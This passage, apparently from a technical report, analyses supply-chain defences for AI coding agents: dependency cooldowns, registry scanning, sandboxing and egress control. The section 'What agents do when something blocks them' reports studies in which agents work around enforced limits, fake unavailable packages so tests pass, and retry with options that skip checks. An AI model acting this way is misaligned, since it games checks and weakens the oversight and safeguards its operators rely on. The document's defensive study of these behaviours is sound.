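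Worms are a different problem because they publish new malicious releases by themselves. Shai-Hulud steals credentials from an infected machine and uses them to publish infected versions of the packages the victim maintains. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports that in May 2026 people claiming to belong to a group called TeamPCP released Shai-Hulud's source code, and copies followed. One of them, ChainDrop, had infected at least 868 packages, across 1,381 versions, by early August. It began with the GitHub account behind Keyv and Cacheable, two libraries for storing temporary data. Together, the infected packages were downloaded two billion times a month.

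A cooldown should work well against a noisy worm, because every infected version is new and has to wait. It could also slow the spread. The worm can steal a maintainer's credentials only after it runs on that person's machine or pipeline, so each maintainer who waits is one fewer source of infected packages. The ChainDrop figures don't test this benefit, because they count infected packages without recording how long each stayed online or whether its maintainer used a cooldown.

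### Packages that stay malicious for years

A cooldown relies on malicious releases being exposed quickly and then removed, and both steps failed in the MALFEX campaign. The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026) attributes the campaign to one person who had published 12 packages since August 2023, eight of them malicious. The malicious packages infected Windows computers with software that stole data or gave the attacker remote control.

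The MALFEX campaign went unexposed for about three years. Ahmed (2026) reported it on 30 September in *MALFEX npm Attack Spreads Windows RAT, Steals Discord and Browser Data*, and three of its eight packages were still on npm a week later. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that advisories didn't cover all of the packages, so a tool that checks packages against known advisories could have missed some.

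One of the three, function-flag, accounted for more than 90% of the campaign's downloads. Its newest version dated from 4 August 2025, so by 7 October 2026 it was 429 days old and would have passed both a one-day wait and Snyk's 21-day wait. The total of 40,767 downloads is not a count of victims, because one machine can download a package repeatedly and the malware worked only on Windows.

The package also fetched its harmful program from a server during installation. An attacker can change what such a server sends without publishing a new version, so the program that runs may be much newer than the package. Other controls help: npm 12 blocks install scripts by default, and an allowlist would refuse the connection.

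npm isn't the only registry with this problem. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to analyse malicious Python packages, cites one that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service. It had been on PyPI since March 2021 when researchers found it in November 2024, after 37,100 downloads.

### Code that waits until the program runs

Blocking install scripts doesn't stop harmful code in the library itself. According to Datadog, such code also takes longer to discover, so its *T* is longer.

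The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package that imitated a legitimate library for keeping data in order and had no malicious install script. Its author uploaded it on 18 June 2026. By the time of the report on 22 September, it had recorded millions of downloads and npm had removed it. After running, the malware deleted its own files and the code that had triggered it, which would have made an infection harder to investigate.

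Checkmarx, a security company that analysed the package, thinks the attackers put the code in the library because npm 12 restricts install scripts. That may be true of the wider campaign, but the first upload came three weeks before npm 12 was released. The attackers may have prepared for the change or had other reasons.

In the date-library job, the tests would run such code soon after installation. If the code had already been public for two months, a seven-day cooldown would not block it, and isolation and egress control would have to limit the harm. For malware that acts at run time, insanitybit recommends separating programs that hold secrets from those with network access.

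### Patient attackers

An attacker willing to put in months or years of effort can easily wait another week for a cooldown to end. The people behind the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include, prepared for far longer than any cooldown lasts. Tanaka and colleagues describe their long campaign to win the maintainer's trust before the backdoor appeared in 2024.

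The discovery also depended heavily on luck, since no routine audit had found the backdoor. As Maric recounts, an engineer named Freund noticed that a login program was using surprising amounts of processor time, traced the cause to XZ's compression library and disclosed the backdoor on 29 March 2024. If the backdoor had run a little faster, it might have stayed hidden for much longer, and a cooldown of several weeks would have expired before anyone was warned.

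The same approach had worked on npm in 2018. A developer persuaded the maintainer of event-stream, who had lost interest in the project, to hand over publishing rights. The new maintainer then added a dependency designed to steal from users of a particular Bitcoin wallet. The guide *Web3 Supply Chain Threats* says the attack went undetected for weeks. Most people who installed event-stream didn't use that wallet, so they were unharmed and had nothing to report.

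Sometimes the trusted maintainer is the attacker. Tanaka and colleagues cite colors, faker and node-ipc, whose maintainers released destructive updates in protest. GitHub says that waiting does little against such sabotage. Waiting may help more when the update breaks programs immediately, since other users will complain, but a maintainer can avoid early detection by delaying the damage.

Outside attackers can use the same delay. If harmful code stays inactive for *s* days and nobody can recognise it until it acts, then *T* is at least *s*, and the attacker can defeat a cooldown by choosing an *s* longer than *d*. Datadog expects patient attackers to do this as cooldowns spread. insanitybit makes a related objection to Woodruff's estimate, that nobody knows how these attacks would have unfolded if everyone had been using a cooldown.

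However, scanners and researchers can read the code while it is inactive, so each extra day of delay gives them another chance to find it. The maintainer may also notice an unauthorised release, or publish a newer version that replaces it before the code acts. A short delay might therefore defeat a one-day cooldown at little risk to the attacker, but to outlast a week-long cooldown, the code must survive a week of inspection.

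## What waiting costs: late fixes, exemptions and reliance on others

A longer wait gives researchers more time to find malicious code, but it also delays harmless releases, which are far more common. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company server that blocks npm and PyPI versions less than seven days old. It blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days, and all the ones Jurković checked were normal releases of familiar tools.

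Most of these delays are only inconvenient, but a late security fix leaves the project running code with a flaw that attackers may already know about.

### Fixes with and without an advisory

Suppose version 2.5.1 of the date library, published on 20 November, fixes a flaw that lets an attacker crash a service by sending it a malformed date. The project has a seven-day cooldown. If an advisory describes the flaw that morning, a tool that exempts security updates, such as Dependabot, proposes 2.5.1 immediately. If the advisory appears on 23 November, the tool can propose it then. Without an advisory, the tool treats 2.5.1 like any other release and holds it until 27 November. The added delay is therefore the length of the cooldown or the time until an advisory appears, whichever is shorter.

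Fixes often come out before their advisories. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) followed 832 flaws in Maven, the main package ecosystem for Java. Developers fixed 43% of them silently, with nothing public connecting the code change to a vulnerability. For about 82% of the flaws with complete dates, whether fixed silently or not, the repaired version came out before the flaw appeared in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public list. The study covers only flaws that eventually reached that list, so it leaves out fixes that nobody announced.

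Projects mostly received these fixes without looking for them. In a sample of 171 pull requests and issues through which projects adopted a fixed version, Hasan and colleagues found only 12 that mentioned the flaw. Many security fixes therefore arrive in routine updates, which a cooldown delays. This is the best evidence for the objection, and an exemption for advisories addresses only part of it.

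The same study shows that neglect delays fixes far more than a cooldown would. Projects with Dependabot's version updates switched on adopted a repaired version a median of 10.4 days after its release, compared with 110.6 days for projects without Dependabot. If a seven-day cooldown added its full length, the median with Dependabot would rise to about 17 days, less than a sixth of the median without it. Teams that set up automatic updates are probably more attentive, so Dependabot may not account for the whole difference. The figures also leave out projects that never adopted the fix. Even flaws that attackers are known to be using take a median of 87 days to patch, according to a Moody's report covered by Poireault (2026) in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*.

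Automatic updates with a cooldown would be a clear improvement for a team that rarely updates. A team whose agents already install every release on its first day would lose more, because the cooldown would cause nearly all of its delay in updating.

### How quickly attackers use a flaw

A week's delay matters more if attackers can use a flaw within days. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the average time between a patch's release and the first attacks on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Negative figures mean attacks began before the patch came out. These averages cover only flaws that attackers used, and network equipment was a major target, so they don't show how quickly attackers exploit a typical JavaScript library.

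AI is now speeding up both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that the change in pace is measurable. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article from the venture capital firm a16z, describe an August campaign in which one person directed a few hundred AI agents at a print-management product. The agents built attacks on two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations.

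Waiting may be especially risky when a security fix has no advisory. Ezra and Zhang quote Amazon's security chief, who warns that AI makes it easier to build an attack from the code changes in a patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose own agents found a flaw before the public patch, working only from a rough idea of what it was. An attacker may therefore understand a fix that has no advisory while update tools still treat it as routine.

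However, attackers don't use most flaws. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that the security company VulnCheck found attackers had exploited just 1% of the flaws discovered with AI. A VulnCheck researcher said AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping attackers use them. That was in July, before the print-server campaign.

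Readers of Brockmeier's *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (2026), an article on the Linux news site LWN, disagreed about how urgent fixes are. One argued that website software needs them immediately. Another replied that if attackers can probe only 1% of sites a day, most sites have days to update. That reader considered a week's delay an acceptable risk for many people, though not for valuable targets, which attackers are likely to probe first. Cheap AI agents weaken that argument because they let one attacker probe many more sites at once.

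### Weighing late fixes against malicious releases

This example compares the two risks for 1,000 web services over a year. The share of malicious releases that each cooldown blocks comes from Santos-Grueiro's count of 41 releases. All other numbers are assumptions.

- Without a cooldown, 50 of the services would install a malicious release.
- Each service receives 20 security fixes that never get an advisory, or 20,000 fixes in all.
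- Attackers use 1% of the flaws behind those fixes, which leaves 200 cases where a delay is dangerous.
- In each of those cases, every day of delay adds one percentage point to the chance of a break-in. Each day of cooldown therefore adds 2 break-ins across the 1,000 services.

The last column shows what happens if attackers work five times faster, so that each day of delay adds 10 break-ins.

| Cooldown | Malicious installs avoided | Break-ins added by late fixes | Break-ins added with faster attackers |
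|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 44 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 days | 49 | 6 | 30 |
| 7 days | 49 | 14 | 70 |

With the slower attackers, every cooldown prevents more harm than it causes, and three days does slightly better than one. With the faster attackers, one day is best and seven days does more harm than good. The benefit levels off after a few days because most known malicious releases are gone by then, but the harm from late fixes keeps growing. Faster attacks are therefore a reason to shorten the cooldown, but not necessarily to drop it.

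Without the exemption for advisories, the cooldown could also delay another 30 fixes a year per service. A seven-day wait would then add 35 break-ins instead of 14 with the slower attackers. The true number would probably be higher, because advisories also show attackers where to look.

The example counts every incident equally, but a malicious release in a well-isolated sandbox may have access to nothing worth stealing, while a break-in at a public service may expose customers' data. The risk of a late fix also depends on where the code runs. Strangers on the internet usually can't reach a test tool on an agent's machine, so fixing it late adds little risk. A team could reasonably set a longer wait for development tools than for the web framework of a public service.

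### Pinning as an indefinite wait

Pinning can delay updates longer than a cooldown does, because a pinned version stays in place until somebody changes it. *Pinning Is Futile* tested whether the extra protection is worth the missed fixes by simulating which versions npm would have chosen on different past dates, with and without pinned direct dependencies.

As expected, pinning left projects with more outdated and vulnerable packages. In projects with many dependencies, it also increased exposure to malicious updates because of how npm resolves versions.

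Unlike pinning in the manifest, an npm or pnpm cooldown covers indirect dependencies and lets each fix through after a few days, so this result doesn't apply directly to cooldowns. But the simulation shows that keeping old versions isn't automatically safe, and that a rule covering only direct dependencies can backfire. He and colleagues also explored collective pinning, in which many packages restrict their versions together, and proposed changes to npm to make this possible.

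### Can attackers use the fast lane?

Exempting security fixes from the cooldown lets them be installed without delay, but may also give attackers a way around it. The risk depends on who decides that a release is urgent. Debian, a Linux distribution, lets each upload carry an urgency label, and one LWN reader asked what would happen if an attacker set it. If publishers could exempt their own releases, anyone who stole a publishing token could skip the wait.

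Woodruff replied in December 2025 that misusing an exemption takes more access than publishing a malicious release. Dependabot, for example, relies on advisories rather than the publisher's description of a release, so an attacker would need both the ability to publish and an advisory that made the malicious version look like the fix.

The reply is convincing when an attacker has only a stolen token. One LWN reader objected that anyone can issue a CVE, the standard identifier for a flaw. Another answered that a CVE would draw attention to the release, which most attackers want to avoid. But an attacker who has taken over a maintainer's whole account might be able to announce a false vulnerability in the maintainer's name.

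Woodruff's argument is weaker when a genuine advisory already exists, because the attacker doesn't have to create one. Suppose version 2.5.1 fixes a real flaw and an attacker publishes a malicious 2.5.2 an hour later. A tool that lifts the cooldown for the whole package, as Hex does, may select 2.5.2. Dependabot switches off the project's pnpm or Yarn cooldown during a security update, which could presumably also let in a new release of an unrelated indirect dependency.

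An attacker could also help write a genuine fix and hide harmful code in it. This is harder than using a stolen password because the attacker must first earn the maintainers' trust as a contributor, but the people behind the XZ backdoor did that.

A narrow exemption avoids most of these problems. It should cover only the exact version listed as the fix in the advisory, and the cooldown should still apply to everything else in the update. An agent that asks for an exemption should have to cite the advisory, and a person or a separate program should check it before the install runs.

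### Who goes first

The third objection is that a cooldown works only because other people don't use one. Paterson (2026) makes this objection most fully in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*. He argues that people who haven't configured a cooldown act as unpaid testers, and that everyone else benefits when an attack on them exposes a malicious release. "I don't want my security to depend on someone else getting hacked first," he writes. He accepts that waiting helps the individual user but considers it neither moral nor sustainable as a standard for everyone.

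Paterson also objects to cooldowns on practical grounds. Every package manager has to build them and every project has to configure them, yet one install command run outside the project can still bypass them.

According to Brockmeier, Woodruff called Paterson's argument "directionally accurate" but objected that users who wait depend mainly on security companies to find malware. Those companies have a financial reason to find it quickly and don't need to become victims to do so. Woodruff had already said that universal adoption of cooldowns was unrealistic because some people will always want the newest version. That seems less certain now that Dependabot, pnpm and Yarn have made a delay the default for many users.

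Some of those companies criticise cooldowns too. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* describes a 24-hour wait as a bet that somebody else will find the malware in that time. It recommends checking each release for unusual behaviour instead, which is what the company's product, Sonatype Firewall, does. ActiveState's *A Cooldown Is Not a Sourcing Strategy* (2026) argues that cooldowns put too much weight on a release's age. ActiveState sells vetted open-source packages, so it also benefits if customers consider waiting inadequate.

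The criticism can be right despite the companies' commercial interest. A version's age doesn't show whether its code is safe, and the MALFEX packages stayed up for years. Still, Sonatype calls a short wait a reasonable safety net, and ActiveState recommends that teams running JavaScript in production adopt a cooldown.

### A holding period at the registry

Paterson's alternative is an upload queue at the registry itself. Today, a new version usually becomes available to everyone within minutes of being uploaded. With a queue, the registry would make it available only after a fixed wait. Debian already works roughly like this, since new packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its "testing" distribution.

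While a release waited in the queue, the registry could run its own checks, give outside scanners access, show the public what had changed and let volunteers try the release. It could also notify the project's maintainers, so that they would learn of an unauthorised release before anyone installed it. That would make a stolen publishing token less useful. The queue would also protect people who have never heard of cooldowns, including a developer who runs a single install command outside any project.

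Paterson suggests paying for this by charging companies for faster manual review when they need a release out quickly. Their releases would still have to pass every automated check.

An upload queue would also delay security fixes, and making queued fixes public could make the delay more dangerous, because attackers could study a fix and build an attack several days before anyone can install it. The registry would therefore also need a way to release urgent fixes early, with the same risk of misuse. However, it would have one trained team to review urgent requests, whereas cooldowns leave that decision to thousands of projects.

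Maintainers would lose time too. One LWN reader describes publishing a small library and immediately using the new version in another project. If three or four such packages depended on one another, each would have to wait in turn. Another reader suggested making a queued version available to anyone who requests it by its exact version number. That would restore much of the convenience, but an agent that had just read the release notes could do the same.

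Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better than cooldowns, but thinks publishers would find it hard to give up instant release. As of April 2026, PyPI had announced no plans for a queue.

npm has since adopted parts of the idea. Its staged publishing, which The Hacker News' *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) describes, keeps a release in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. An attacker who controls only the pipeline can no longer publish alone. However, the queue waits for a person's approval rather than for a set period. It is also optional, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026), so it protects only packages whose maintainers choose it.

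A much shorter wait applies to all new npm releases. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced in July that npm would scan each new package before anyone could install it. The scan typically takes about five minutes, and npm then publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for human review.

In *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious packages, welcomes the change but points out that GitHub hasn't published a detection rate. GitHub said in April that it already scanned every npm version and had a person confirm each detection, because even a 1% false-alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. People can't review that many cases in five minutes each, so OpenSourceMalware suspects that blocking is now automatic. It expects the scan to catch crude malware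 but miss code that waits for a trigger and packages whose first version is clean, so a scan this short can't replace a wait of several days.

### What automated scanners find and miss

If everyone waited to install new releases, scanners and researchers would have to find the malicious ones without the help of early victims. Scanning helps a registry only if it catches enough of them without overwhelming staff with false alarms. PyPI began a scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it produced too many false alarms.

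Newer results are better. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a machine-learning detector on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. The detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised 2.18 false alarms a day, so slightly more than half of its alarms were real. Reviewing the false ones would take a few minutes a day. One of the four researchers works at Endor Labs, which sells software supply chain security. The test doesn't show how many malicious packages the detector missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

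npm is a harder case because it is larger. If a 1% false-alarm rate would affect hundreds of legitimate releases a day, the 0.1% rate that Montaruli and colleagues aimed for would still affect tens.

Attackers can also disguise their code. In the same study, automatically rewritten malware got past several existing detectors 87% of the time. Training the new detector on disguised samples made it 2.5 times more robust and helped it find six more disguised packages, but the retrained detector missed two ordinary ones that the earlier version had caught.

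*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 tools on 6,420 known malicious packages and 7,288 popular harmless ones. The tools caught between 44% and 99% of the malicious packages, and between 50% and almost 100% of their alarms were correct. The best tool, IntelGuard, scored 96% on a measure that combines these two rates. It uses a language model to compare each package with reports of earlier malware. A similar tool that used the same model to judge the code alone had a detection rate 49 percentage points lower.

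These scores probably overstate how well the tools would work as registry scanners. Nearly half the test packages were malicious, while almost all new releases on a registry are harmless, so false alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms. Also, every malicious package in the test had already been discovered.

Guo and colleagues found several weaknesses that explain the misses. Tools that analyse only a package's code can't detect about 21% of the malware, because the attack is elsewhere, for example in package.json. Malware that checks its environment before acting was the hardest to catch, with the tools finding only about half of it on average. Detectors also become less effective over time. One machine-learning tool's performance fell from 87% to 39% between 2021 and 2023 as attackers moved to short, simple code that looks much like ordinary software.

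About 80% of the malware used no techniques to evade detection, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the lack of compulsory scanning before publication. npm has now introduced such a scan, so attackers may put more effort into hiding their code, which would make the scores less reliable.

InfoQ quotes insanitybit's argument that a cooldown gives scanners time to work and doesn't depend on up-to-date detection rules. If the five-minute scan misses a malicious release, outside companies can still catch it before it harms anyone by running it in a sandbox, comparing it with earlier versions and scanning it again as they learn about new attacks. But early users notice some problems that scanners miss, such as the slow logins that exposed the XZ backdoor, and such attacks would probably go undetected for longer if nearly everyone waited.

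## One malicious release followed through a protected pipeline

Suppose an attacker takes over the date library and publishes a malicious version 2.5.1 at 9 a.m. on 20 November. The agent starts its upgrade at noon, and the registry removes the release that evening. The team has a seven-day cooldown, runs the agent in a microVM, lets it connect to only a few sites and has a separate job open the pull request. If the cooldown works, the agent can't install 2.5.1 and the attack fails. To show what the other controls do, each stage below assumes that the earlier controls have failed.

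### From version selection to release

The installer first chooses a version. The cooldown should make it skip 2.5.1, which is three hours old, and take 2.4.1. The installer may not record the version it skipped, but a package server can explain a refusal. Cloudsmith's commercial server returns an error that names the policy and can include a contact or a link to the exemption process. An old installer may not enforce the cooldown. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) mentions a postmortem of an attack on Nx in which an old version of pnpm had ignored the cooldown. According to *Dependency cooldowns in rust* (Security and stuff, 2026), versions of Cargo before 1.100 print a warning and install the new package anyway. In the date-library job, an installer that ignored the cooldown would select 2.5.1 and record it in the lockfile.

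Egress control doesn't stop the download, because the allowlist includes the package source. A package server can refuse the version if it is too new, or if an administrator has blocked it after researchers exposed it. The team can also use the server's log to find which machines fetched 2.5.1, in case it has to rebuild them. If the download succeeds, the malicious code is on the disk but hasn't run yet.

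The malicious code may run during installation, if the project allows the package's install script, or a few minutes later when the tests load the library. Cancelling the install after the script has started may not help. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign in which the malware still stole credentials. Once the code is running, isolation determines what it can access. It may leave little evidence, since most activity inside a microVM isn't visible from the host. If the code escapes, it can access anything on the host.

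Inside the sandbox, the code finds the project's source files, some placeholders and a throwaway database password. GitHub designed its agent workflows to log potentially sensitive actions in the agent's container, such as reading environment variables, and authenticated requests at the API proxy. If the sandbox contained a real credential, the team should treat it as stolen, even if no log shows that anything read it.

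The code needs an outbound connection to send out what it found. The firewall blocks the connection to the attacker's server and logs the attempt, which is probably the clearest warning in the sequence. If the data leaves through a permitted service instead, the log may look normal, and the team can't get the data back.

The tests pass, so the agent unwittingly proposes a lockfile that contains 2.5.1, and the malicious code doesn't have to change the repository itself. Staged writes limit where the proposal can go but don't detect that the version is malicious. A pipeline that checks the age of each lockfile entry before installing anything can still reject the proposal. Otherwise, a reviewer may well merge it. According to StepSecurity's chief executive, quoted by ReversingLabs, Renovate and Dependabot opened pull requests to adopt compromised pipeline steps after the March compromise of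 Trivy, a security scanner. People merged them, and the affected pipelines leaked secrets on every run.

After the merge, the build machine installs 2.5.1 too. If that machine also holds the publishing keys, the attacker can publish malicious versions of the team's own packages. A separate release job that uses trusted publishing reduces this risk. Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration* (2026) reports that npm now lets maintainers set up trusted publishing for many packages at once. The registry records what the pipeline published and when. Even if the keys are safe, the finished product still contains the malicious library. If that product is itself a package, its users' own cooldowns may be the only thing that stops the code from spreading further.

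### The three controls against five failures

A fresh malicious release is the case that suits a cooldown best. Other failures depend more on the sandbox and the network rules.

| Failure | Cooldown | Isolation | Egress control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh malicious release | Keeps it out if someone exposes it during the wait and the registry removes it | Limits the code to what the sandbox contains | Blocks unlisted destinations, but not misuse of permitted ones |
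| Long-lived malicious package | No effect once the package is older than the wait | Same as above | Same as above |
| Prompt injection | Helps only if the instructions involve a very new package | Limits which files and credentials a manipulated agent can use | Same as above |
| The agent's own mistake | Prevents a hasty upgrade to a new release | Protects files outside the sandbox, but not the project itself | Blocks accidental uploads to unlisted sites |
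| Sandbox flaw | May keep out a package that would exploit it | Fails, unless a second boundary holds | Works only if something outside the compromised machine enforces it |

The table also doesn't cover some ordinary mistakes. Sharma and colleagues found that agents declared outdated dependencies in 29% of runs with Claude Opus and 39% with a DeepSeek model. None of the three controls rejects an old version with known vulnerabilities, so a team also needs to check its dependencies against published advisories.

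Isolation and egress control also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out sensitive files such as SSH keys, and without file limits, it could tamper with the system to regain network access.

### Why success rates can't simply be multiplied

If a cooldown misses 5% of malicious releases and network rules fail to contain 10%, it is tempting to conclude that only 0.5% would get past both. That is correct only if the two controls fail independently. The general rule is:

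P(both fail) = P(cooldown fails) × P(network rules fail, given that the cooldown failed)

The last term is probably higher than the network rules' ordinary failure rate, because a release that outlasts a cooldown is more likely to come from a patient attacker, who may also have planned to use a permitted service. Published success rates also come from different tests, so multiplying the share of famous npm attacks that a cooldown would have stopped by a model's success rate against prompt injection doesn't give a meaningful result.

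A shared component can make the combination much weaker. OpenAI's July incident involved a package cache that was also the sandbox's only permitted network route. Suppose a team's cache enforces the cooldown as well as controlling network access, with these assumed numbers:

- While the cache works, the cooldown misses 5% of malicious releases and the network rules fail to contain 10%, independently of each other.
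- For 2% of malicious releases, the cache is misconfigured or compromised, and both controls fail.

About 25 of every 1,000 malicious releases result in a successful theft (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.10). A team that tested each control separately would find that the cooldown fails for 6.9% of releases and the network rules for 11.8%. Multiplying those rates would underestimate the thefts at about 8 per 1,000.

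| Arrangement | Successful thefts per 1,000 malicious releases |
|---|---|
| Separate components, each with its own independent 2% failure rate | 8 |
| One shared cache | 25 |
| One shared cache, with a cooldown that misses nothing while the cache works | 20 |
| One shared cache that fails half as often | 15 |

Making the cache more reliable helps more than perfecting the cooldown. Separating the two controls helps most, by putting the network rules on a firewall that keeps working if an attacker controls the cache.

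Publication dates are another possible shared weak point. *Cool down before you install* (Shibata, 2026) explains that Bundler allows any version whose source gives no date. By default, pnpm does the same. If a company's package server stopped supplying dates, both installers would stop enforcing the wait. Sharing one machine creates a similar problem. GitHub runs its firewall, API proxy and MCP gateway in separate containers on the same pipeline machine, so an agent that took over the machine's kernel could defeat all three.

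One way to find such weak points is to assume that the attacker already controls the agent and list what must still work. Podala Narasimha does this for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. The list includes the kernel, the container software, the gateway, the policy engines and the service that issues identities, some of which support several controls at once. As a backup, Kubernetes itself rejects certain changes from agents, such as deleting a running service, even if an agent uses a stolen token to bypass the gateway.

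### Who holds the settings

An agent can change a cooldown stored in the project's files, so the setting needs to be stored elsewhere. AWS shows how to set npm's cooldown for a whole machine, in a file that an agent can't edit without administrator rights. But npm gives project settings and command options priority over that file, so the agent may still be able to override the cooldown.

When a developer requests a version that is too new, Cargo's error message recommends an older version but also gives the setting that permits the new one. If someone uses that setting once, Cargo records the version in the lockfile and installs it without an error from then on. This helps a developer with a good reason to hurry, but an agent trying to finish its task will see the same message and could use the setting too.

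A package server that the agent can't administer should therefore enforce the cooldown, as at Jurković's company, with the public registries blocked. Chainguard's *Library policies* describes server-side rules with a preview mode, which records what a policy would block without blocking it. This mode is a good way to introduce a cooldown, as long as somebody later switches it to enforcement. The server can also hold approved exceptions, which the agent shouldn't be able to create. A check in the pipeline needs the same protection, so if its script is in the repository, the pipeline should run a copy that the agent's pull request can't change.

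Allowlists need a similar arrangement. By default, Claude Code merges the writable folders listed in the administrator, user and project settings, so a project can add folders but can't remove the administrator's. For network access, administrators can turn on `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, which blocks every domain outside the centrally managed list without asking the user.

Monitoring can reveal that a cooldown setting has disappeared, but perhaps too late. Elastic describes a tool that checks npm's settings files every six hours and reports any that no longer contain a cooldown. Many malicious releases are published and removed in less than six hours.

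People weaken settings too. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks. So the person running the agent also shouldn't be able to remove the limits on unattended work without someone else noticing.

### What agents do when something blocks them

Agents seldom stop when they hit a limit. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks under three levels of restriction. The strictest level had a network allowlist, mostly read-only files and no administrator rights. The operating system and a proxy enforced these limits, and nobody told the agents about them.

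About a third of the trials under the strictest rules were blocked at least once. Trials that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refusals. On the tasks that were still possible, the share of runs that ended unusually early barely changed, from 2.4% without restrictions to 2.7%. In a closer look at 200 runs by one agent on two tasks, almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building tools from source or finding substitute data.

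These workarounds stayed within the enforced limits, so the study shows persistence rather than disobedience. But a persistent agent can still defeat the purpose of a rule. For example, if npm's cooldown blocks version 2.5.1, the agent might get the same code from another permitted source that has no cooldown.

An agent may also fake a package it can't get. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested agents on projects that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. Without a rule against it, the agent created a fake replacement or otherwise made the tests pass in all 16 runs. A direct rule in the prompt reduced this to 15 of 24 runs. The same rule in the project's documentation had little effect (21 of 24, against 24 of 24 without it), partly because many agents never opened the file.

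A different agent, built for the study, had both a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. It faked nothing in 16 runs with two models. This is a student project with small samples, and transferring the method to two existing agents required a dedicated reporting tool for both and, for one, a prompt that put less emphasis on passing tests. The finding is still useful for cooldowns, because a blocked version can make a task temporarily impossible, and the agent then needs a way to report that.

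Deliberate attempts to cross a stated boundary seem rarer. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested whether a one-page rules file in the repository restrains agents. Behind an enforcement gate, agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. One agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, made all five attempts, and the gate blocked them. In a separate test without a gate, agents added a planted package in 1 of 45 runs.

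These numbers are too small to show whether the rules file helped, and a mistake in the test script kept Dhuri from comparing ungated runs with and without the file for most of the boundaries. But the gate stopped every forbidden request, regardless of how the agent had interpreted the rules. Anthropic gives a similar example from ordinary work, in which a deployment failed a preliminary check, the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check, and auto mode blocked the retry.

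The evidence doesn't support relying on written rules to hold a cooldown or an allowlist in place.

### What to put in each stage

Published designs differ in their details, but they can be combined into four stages with different access.

| Stage | What runs there | Network access | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency preparation | A package server that enforces the cooldown and blocks known malicious versions | The public registries, which no other stage can reach directly for downloads | Its own, which no job can read |
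| Agent run | The agent and its tests, in a disposable sandbox | The package server, the model and the repository, through a proxy | None that the agent can read and reuse elsewhere |
| Build | The proposed code, on a fresh machine that installs exactly what the lockfile lists | The package server and any service the tests need | None that can change the repository or publish |
| Release | A separate job that publishes the finished files without running the project's code | The destination for the release | A short-lived publishing credential |

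Trent recommends using the private package server and blocking direct connections to public registries. The build should disable install scripts except for packages that need them, and publishing should have its own workflow. Most of the agent stage comes from GitHub's design.

Podala Narasimha adds a way to decide which agent jobs need more protection. The most dangerous jobs combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powers, and a way to communicate or make changes outside. Removing any one of the three limits the damage. The date-library job must read strangers' code and text, so the team should remove sensitive credentials from the agent run and restrict its connections.

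There is little evidence of how well these designs stop attacks. Podala Narasimha reports no measured success rates, and GitHub's account describes an architecture but includes no tests of it. Davidovich and colleagues measured how restrictions affected task completion and cost, but not security. Under the strictest rules, every agent's completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Part of the drop in completion occurred because seven of the 89 tasks became impossible.

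A team can predict much of this effect before it involves an agent. For 50 tasks, the benchmark's standard solution still worked under the strictest rules, and the agents' success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For 32 others, only a different solution worked, and the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A team should therefore run its normal build and tests inside the restricted environment first. If they fail, it can add the missing tool or a narrow network rule instead of leaving an agent to search for a workaround.

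### Recovery when the malicious code did run

Uninstalling version 2.5.1 doesn't undo what it did. Trent cites a report from the security company Rubrik in which stealing credentials or other secrets was the main aim of about 52.5% of software supply chain incidents. The attacker may keep using stolen credentials long after the package is removed. Some campaigns also planted fake programs on infected machines or added the attacker's SSH keys. A sensible order for recovery follows.

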